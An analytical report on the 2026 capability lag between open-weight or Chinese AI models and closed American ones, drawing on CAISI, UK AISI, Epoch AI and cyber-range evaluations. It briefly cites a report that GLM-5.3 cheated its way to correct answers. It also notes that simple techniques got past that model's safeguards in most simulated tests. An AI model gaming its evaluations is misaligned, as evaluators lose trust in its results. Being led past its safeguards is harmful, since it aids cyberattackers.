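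On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code, Opus 5.5 scored 46% and no open-weight model scored above 28%.

Scores on the index also depend on how long the models may work. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task. The lower score is 11 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro's published score. Headline gaps are based on the leaders' most expensive settings, which is the right comparison for the limits of capability but not for what a typical customer buys.

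### American open-weight models

In 2024 the best-known open-weight models were American. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the models people hailed as close to the frontier used to be almost always Meta's Llamas, but that in the year to February 2026 they all came from China. Cloutier and colleagues think the momentum from DeepSeek-R1 ended with Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025.

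Several US companies returned to releasing open-weight models in 2026. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, said of Meta's October releases, "US open weights are back!", and Amazon followed with Ergo. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is the best American open-weight model and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo ranks fourth among open-weight models and 32nd overall on the Agent Arena Index, only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small from the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

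Amazon's own results are more favorable to Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests Amazon reports, but Ergo wins all three of Amazon's private tests, including the one for software engineering, where it scored 65.4% to Kimi's 58.6%. Moonshot may have trained Kimi more heavily for the public tests, or tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses may suit Amazon's model. Which model is better will remain uncertain until somebody else runs both on private tasks.

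The gap between these two models, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the closed leaders is much clearer. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 13.1%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. But Ergo beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, on all three private tests, so its lag on those tests is probably under eight months. That is consistent with Raschka's figure of 177 days.

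## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. On 1 May 2026, about a week after DeepSeek released its open-weight V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. DeepSeek's technical report had put the lag at three to six months. CAISI thought the scores in that report implied an even shorter lag, since they placed V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

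CAISI and DeepSeek were testing the same model and disagreed because they had chosen different tests. Most of CAISI's gap comes from three benchmarks.

### How CAISI ran the test

CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. The list has nine benchmarks in five domains, and two of the benchmarks are held out. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A few third parties may have seen that part. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. In each PortBench task, the model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

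| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
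| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **Overall score** | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

CAISI calculates the overall score using the simplest form of item response theory, which has no slopes. It estimates a difficulty for each task, whereas Epoch AI estimates one for each benchmark. The fit covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Each domain has equal weight, split equally among its benchmarks, so ARC-AGI-2 counts three times as much as each mathematics test.

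On tests where the model works as an agent, every model had the same supporting software and the same budget of weighted tokens, which was one million for PortBench and the cyber test and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. A token is a word or a piece of one. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens at 23%, and total input tokens, including everything the agent rereads at each step, at 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, receives 300,000 new ones and reads 10 million in total therefore uses 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 weighted tokens. A budget in dollars would have let cheaper models work longer.

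CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, then reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check the setup. The match makes a serious hosting fault unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that the long agent runs worked properly, because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions.

### What a gap of 460 points means

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A gap of 460 points multiplies them by

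10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time. On a harder task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek succeeds about 7% of the time. On an easy task that DeepSeek solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds more than 99% of the time, and a user would hardly notice the difference.

Even the benchmarks with wide gaps seem to show a smaller difference than this. On ARC-AGI-2, scores of 79% and 46% differ by a factor of only 4.4 in odds. This is probably because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models solve all the easy half of a test, but GPT-5.5 solves 50% of the hard half and DeepSeek 7%. Their total scores are then 75% and 53%, which differ by a factor of less than three in odds, even though the factor on each hard task is 14.

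The scores also give a rough rate of progress at the frontier. If GPT-5's score is also about 800, the best American models gained some 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or between 50 and 60 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month of progress and matters far less than the choice of tests.

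### Three benchmarks produce most of the gap

DeepSeek was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics contests and within six on both science tests. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five and was one point behind on the other. Anyone who looked only at these five tests would conclude that DeepSeek had caught up with a model from February. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implies about the same.

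However, these tests can't show a large gap because the best models already score close to the maximum. GPT-5.5 scored at least 96% on four of the five.

DeepSeek was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, 34 behind on PortBench and 39 behind on the cyber test. These three of the nine benchmarks carry half of the total weight, because ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test each make up a whole domain. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics and science could reasonably weight the tests differently and get a much shorter lag.

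Developers can't train on held-out questions, which may explain part of the pattern but probably not all of it. The software results look like a clear example of this effect, with DeepSeek 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench.

But OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%, compared with DeepSeek's drop from 74% to 44%. If training towards public tests explains DeepSeek's drop, OpenAI must have done about as much of it with its own small model. PortBench may instead be better at separating strong models from middling ones. The cyber test also supports this explanation, since it is public and DeepSeek's gap was widest there.

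CAISI's results are therefore good evidence that demanding tasks reveal differences between models that exam questions don't, and weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained for the public tests. The WeirdML team's comparison of held-out and public tests covered more benchmarks, so it is better evidence about the effect of keeping a test secret, although difficulty could partly explain those results too.

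### Eight months and Epoch AI's four

Epoch AI's index, which relies much more on public benchmarks, also puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5. So the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four doesn't come from a disagreement about how good V4 Pro is.

Part of it comes from the choice of model. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, not the most capable overall. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scores almost two points higher on Epoch AI's index.

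The rest comes mostly from how the months are counted. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier barely moved between GPT-5's release and Gemini 3 Pro's in November 2025. Counting from GPT-5's release, when the frontier first reached DeepSeek's level, gives a lag of eight months. Counting from the last day before a clearly better model appeared, which is closer to Epoch AI's method, gives a little over five.

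CAISI fitted trend lines to each country's record-setting models, and these are also roughly eight months apart. One quiet autumn therefore does not fully explain the longer figure.

### CAISI's other general tests

CAISI's tests from 2025 found the same uneven pattern, though they did not estimate a lag in months. In September 2025, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

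Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than V3.1. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest (93% to 92%) and was three points behind it on GPQA. On SWE-Bench Verified it solved 56% of tasks, against 67% for Claude Opus 4, which was already an old model. This is another case of a Chinese model doing worse on agent work even when the test questions are public.

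In the next general test, a Chinese model was closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had similar overall capability to GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so the lag was about six months.

That is two months less than DeepSeek's, but the tests had changed. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, which removed the abstract reasoning domain, and had added a test of writing exploits to the cyber domain. PortBench was now the only held-out capability test. If CAISI kept its equal weights, the share of held-out tests fell from 30% to about 13%.

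GLM-5.2 also did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench (42% against 44%, well within the margin of error). On the public software, science and mathematics tests, the two models scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 did score higher on the older cyber test, 39% against an estimated 32%. Some of the apparent catching up is probably real, but a good part of it may come from the new mix of tests.

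Like DeepSeek, Z.ai had rated its own model more highly than CAISI did. It described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored far below even Opus 4.6.

CAISI has since published two assessments that cover only cyber capability, so they don't update the general figure of six to eight months. One is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), and the other is the September test of GLM-5.3 mentioned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

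### Why a 2.7% gap says little about months

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. The two figures presumably come from different measures, since 3% would not be a record low after 2.7%.

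Stanford's figure comes from a leaderboard on which users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the answer they prefer. The leaderboard turns these votes into chess-style ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that users will prefer the leader's answer. If the best model has a rating of about 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, and users prefer the best model's answers about 56% of the time.

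The percentage is meaningless because these ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted votes unchanged but shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. CAISI's scale has no natural zero either. DeepSeek's score is 37% below GPT-5.5's, but it would be 20% below if both scores were 1,000 points higher.

The 56% is more informative, but converting it to months would require knowing how fast the leader's rating has been rising. Votes depend on tone, length and layout as well as ability. When both models answer an everyday question correctly, the better one gains few extra votes for being able to solve much harder problems. A Chinese model can therefore nearly tie on this leaderboard and still be many months behind on long software tasks, which few voters test.

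### Reasons to doubt the result

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. In May CAISI promised a detailed description, but the July report gave only a few lines. Outsiders can't tell whether the tasks happen to suit American models or the scoring contains mistakes.

CAISI's PortBench questions are also a little less secret from the American developers than from the Chinese ones. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so DeepSeek and Z.ai never received the questions. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, which meant sending the questions to outside servers. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on them.

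CAISI also has a stake in the answer, because it is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. When CAISI published its 2025 test of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

These are good reasons to want outside confirmation, and there is some for V4 Pro. Epoch AI, which has no government backing, also ranks it next to GPT-5. In CAISI's evaluation, PortBench carries only a tenth of the weight, ARC-AGI-2 comes from a private foundation, and anyone can run the cyber test. DeepSeek has at least as strong an interest in the outcome as CAISI, and it chose which benchmarks to report.

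CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. In 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It also tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it.

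Choosing the benchmarks in advance stops CAISI from picking tests that suit it, but it doesn't solve the harder problem that the Commerce Department can withhold a report it finds inconvenient. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do.

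Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary in August to explain press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments. CAISI had lost two directors since April. Even if each published test is sound, together they may not be representative of what CAISI has found. It isn't clear which way that would bias the estimated lag, because officials might hold back results showing a small lag to advertise an American lead, or results showing a large one to warn that the lead is shrinking.

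## The lag in cyber capability

Estimates in 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability (the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks). Each estimate is the time an open-weight model took to match an earlier closed model's test score. Attackers may gain the capability earlier or later than that, and defenders may need longer to protect themselves.

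### The British study of July 2026

The most detailed estimate comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models for cyber capability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight suit experts. Each model had five attempts at each task.

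On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, and it kept pace with them at all four difficulty levels. AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag between five and eight months. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

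The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete a long sequence of dependent steps without help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier.

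The low end of AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months is therefore GLM-5.2's lag on the narrow tasks, and the high end is its lag on the ranges. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but outsiders can't check by how much, because AISI did not publish the 2025 tests.

The US government's testers at CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. By their measure, GLM-5.2 was four months behind in this area and six months behind overall.

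AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| | | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

One range run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with V4 Pro. Extra attempts are only useful if the model sometimes succeeds, so low prices matter most for tasks just within an open-weight model's reach. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, whose prices may differ. It also thinks it slightly underestimated those models because it did not tune its setup for them.

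### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with general benchmark scores close to the leaders'. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber capability, which they found to be well below the frontier. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public 41-task benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives credit for partial progress. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an average score of 76.2% for the leading US models.

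| Measure | Best US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32% | 24% |
| ExploitBench tasks taken to the highest level | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | – |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 6 or 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |

Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 tasks at the highest level, so its true success rate there is unlikely to be above about 7%, compared with roughly half for the best US models. The US models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the table compares what the models can do. Ordinary customers of the US companies would get less help than these scores suggest.

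UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

Results on The Last Ones, a cyber range, give a rough estimate of the lag. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, and AISI reported the model's results in April. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, but in only one of ten runs. If catching up means completing the range in more than half of runs, Kimi K3 had not caught up.

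### Estimates since the summer

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, 16 October) ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, as the best open-weight model on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They put Mythos Preview at 165 and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

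The estimate of six to seven months covers spring to October. Ending the count at GLM-5.3's release in August shortens it by about two months, to roughly four to five. AISI counts from release to release, so the two estimates agree more closely than their headline figures do.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 long, multistage scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has seen so far from an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. This comparison is loose, but it suggests a longer lag than the narrow tests do.

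The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, which tested the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's result may understate Moonshot's cyber capability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before it released the weights. If other Chinese developers do the same, the cyber lag of open-weight models will become a less reliable measure of China's.

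### Why long tasks show a larger lag

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a model completes each step with probability p, and each step depends on the one before, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A model that completes 93% of single steps finishes a 32-step cyber range about 10% of the time, as Kimi K3 did, while one that completes 98.7% finishes about 65% of the time, as the best US models did. On a test of single steps, these two models would score less than 6 percentage points apart.

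This is a simplification, because real steps differ in difficulty and models tend to get stuck at the hard ones. The formula predicts that the two models would complete about 12 and 26 steps on average, fewer than the 17 and 28.5 that UK AISI and CAISI measured.

Compounding explains a larger score gap on long tasks, but it doesn't by itself explain a longer lag in months. If GLM-5.2 were as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, it would also match Opus 4.6 on a 32-step range. Instead, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, matching only the older Opus 4.5. So either a particular step was too hard for it, or it was worse at something that short tasks hardly test, such as keeping to a plan or recovering from a mistake. AISI says it can't tell from its data which explanation is correct.

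Clark favours the second. He suspects that open-weight models often look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 fit this to some extent. On a shorter test that used public code, the model's memory of that code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Memory is probably less useful in a long exercise on an unfamiliar network. However, Irregular saw closed models rely on memory too, so it isn't clear that memory favours open-weight models in particular.

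The difference between four and seven months is also imprecise. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were successive versions of the same model, released less than three months apart, so a slightly worse result was enough to add that time to GLM-5.2's lag. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

### Thresholds that an average can hide

Some capabilities matter mainly once a model can complete the whole task, and an average score can rise a long way before then. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored more than 40% of the US models' average and a third higher than GLM-5.2, but it did not reach the highest level on any task.

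The mix of tasks has a similar effect. Only eight of AISI's 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, so a model that solved only the other 62 would score 89%. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level, so it doesn't have this weakness relative to that model. But Opus 4.6 came out in February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The July estimate therefore measured how quickly followers had reached the level before those jumps, and AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether followers would repeat them.

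By autumn they had largely done so, as the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Meanwhile, the leading models began to solve AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete a range described as AISI's hardest, presumably also Zero Energy.

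Such jumps can happen even when the underlying ability improves gradually. In the simple model above, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing 32 steps from 3% to 72%. Followers can therefore seem harmless on a long task for months and then become capable of it within one or two releases, so the lag at one threshold is only a rough guide to the lag at the next.

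### The preparation window

AISI measures the lag largely because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Once a closed model can find serious weaknesses in software, its developer can offer it to defenders first. They can then find and repair as many weaknesses as possible before a comparable open-weight model appears.

Anthropic tried to use this window by restricting the release of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the programme. They consider Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview and report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion. GLM-5.3 is still 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber scale.

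If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, the window that opened in April closed in August, after four to five months. It already looked short in June, when the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agreed with the reasoning it attributed to the agencies, that the capability could no longer be limited to well-meaning users.

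The effects of a window closing are less clear. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an argument from early autumn that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine", because there was little public evidence of new harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert still largely holds this view but is now "nervous about it", and expects an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because defenders also use AI to find weaknesses.

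### Why the lag is not the same as the time to prepare

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) raises a more basic objection to treating the lag as a window. It distinguishes the calendar time before a public release from both the time a given attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute for the restricted model and the time defenders need to put protection in place.

The time before attackers can use a new capability can be shorter than the release-date lag, because a state agency might steal a closed model's weights or buy access through an intermediary. It can also be longer, because an attacker needs costly servers and some skill to run a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

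The lag doesn't affect how long defenders need to protect users. After a weakness is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. They found that GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in recent versions of the Firefox browser. Publishing a fix can therefore expose users to attack until they install it.

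Commey calculates the chance that a defender finishes in time. Suppose that defenders complete deployment at an average rate of μ per year, that attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and that a public release ends the window after τ years. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the probability that the defender is ready before either event is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

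In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers only three months (λ = 4). A one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would hardly raise that rate, because the attackers usually finish first.

The illustrative baseline in the same paper is more favourable and assumes that defenders need about five months on average and attackers just over a year. Commey's window ends when the developer publishes its own weights, but a rival's open-weight release would have much the same effect. If the window is as long as AISI's lag, the formula gives a success rate of about 50% for four months and 63% for seven. The defender and attacker times are assumptions, so the results only show how much depends on the speed of deployment.

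Restricting a model also delays defenders who are not given access. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders need about 17 months on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, over four months longer than sophisticated attackers do. But less capable attackers have few other ways to get a strong model and would gain almost the whole capability from an open release, so the delay to defenders does not mean that developers should publish dangerous models at once.

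## The dispute over Kimi K3 in July 2026

When the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, estimates of how far China was behind the United States ranged from a few weeks to 11 months. Most of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. The longest were forecasts of when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic launched in April. Moonshot's next model probably matched it in the autumn, earlier than forecast.

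### The release and the headlines

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index. That put it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

K3 also came first in a web-design ranking run by the testing platform Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' work. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports ratings of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol. On the usual chess-style scale, a 48-point lead means voters prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3 placed considerably lower on Arena's overall text ranking, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*.

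Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* relied mainly on Arena's rankings and on K3's price, which it put at 40% below that of Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis also found K3 cheaper than Opus 4.8, at $0.94 per task compared with $1.80, but its price advantage over Sol was much smaller. Sol cost $1.04 per task and scored higher than K3.

Moonshot itself claimed less than the headlines did. Its announcement conceded that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and Sol.

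### The case that China had caught up

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the strongest claim about China's progress in a report titled *China has caught up in frontier AI*. The conventional view had been that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap* quotes Fedasiuk's conclusion that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Fedasiuk told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Nightly, that if Chinese models kept improving, the United States and China would compete over deploying frontier capability rather than building it.

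The Artificial Analysis ranking supports the figure of a few weeks. Only two models ranked above K3: Anthropic's Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and OpenAI's Sol, released seven days earlier.

K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, a test that uses private office projects Moonshot could not have trained on. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, close behind Fable 5's 1,574 and 727 points above Moonshot's previous model, K2.6. K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Even so, the result is better evidence for Fedasiuk's view than the web-design ranking is, because training towards public tests cannot easily explain it.

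### What the benchmarks left out

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01, who also posts as Lisan al Gaib, classified 12 of the benchmarks as tests of vision, 12 as tests of agentic work, 8 as tests of coding, and 3 as tests of knowledge and reasoning.

None of the 35 tests covered work with very long documents, cyber capability, biology, chemistry or demanding mathematics, and none measured how many tokens K3 needed to reach its answers. scaling01 accepts that K3's coding was comparable to that of the best American models but argues that the tests can't show that K3 was better than Sol overall.

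K3's clearest weakness was mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. K3 also scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A week later, a joint British and American test found that K3's cyber capability was also well below the frontier.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, adds in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, and expects the model to be somewhat less capable in practice than its scores imply. Mowshowitz treats the scores as proof that K3 is a strong model, but not that it is at the frontier. Some OpenAI employees were more impressed. One, who posts as roon, considered K3 at least equal to the best public models, but also expected people to find it less useful than its scores suggested.

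### K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

To get a broader measure, scaling01 estimated K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before Epoch AI had published one. The first attempt converted K3's Artificial Analysis score. That index runs from 0 to 100 and the ECI has no limits, so scaling01 first applied the transformation

ln(score / (100 − score)),

which stretches out the ends of the bounded scale. The transformation cut the average conversion error by 37%. It gave K3 an ECI of 158.3, with an 80% interval of 154.5 to 162.0.

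While scaling01 was writing, Epoch AI released its first results for K3. With these and Moonshot's own results, the ECI could be calculated directly from about eight benchmarks, including FrontierMath. It came to 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The score was lower because the mix of tests was different and now reflected K3's weakness in mathematics.

By September, Epoch AI had more results and put K3 at 157.3. The preliminary score was almost 2 points too low, equivalent to about a month and a half of progress at the frontier's usual pace. But other models' scores had also changed, and K3 still ranked between the same two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6).

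### How far back K3's level was

These two neighbours give scaling01's main estimate of the backward-looking lag, 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 made the same calculation with the Artificial Analysis index, and repeated both with trend lines:

| Scale | Point of comparison | Lag on 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest model above: Fable 5, 9 June | 1.2 months |
| | Nearest model below: Opus 4.8, 28 May | 1.6 months |
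| | Trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI | Nearest model above: GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 months |
| | Nearest model below: GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 5.3 months |
| | Trend lines | 6.1 months |

The first two rows show a gap of five to seven weeks, which agrees with Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks." The ECI rows are closer to the older view that Fedasiuk rejected.

Both scales place K3 at nearly the same level. Artificial Analysis put it just above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's September data, it is just below them, with Opus 4.8 at 157.7 and GPT-5.5 at 158.7. The difference is only about a point, but it determines which model was the first to beat K3, and so where the count of K3's lag starts. If K3 narrowly beats all the spring models, the count starts with Fable 5 in June. If it narrowly loses to them, the count starts with GPT-5.4 Pro in March.

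The estimate that K3 lagged by only a few weeks depends on K3 winning several near-ties, and on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to the kinds of task on which K3 was strongest. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index at the time, according to scaling01, who considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general capability. Four to five months is the better estimate of K3's general lag, although someone choosing a model for web design could reasonably ignore that lag.

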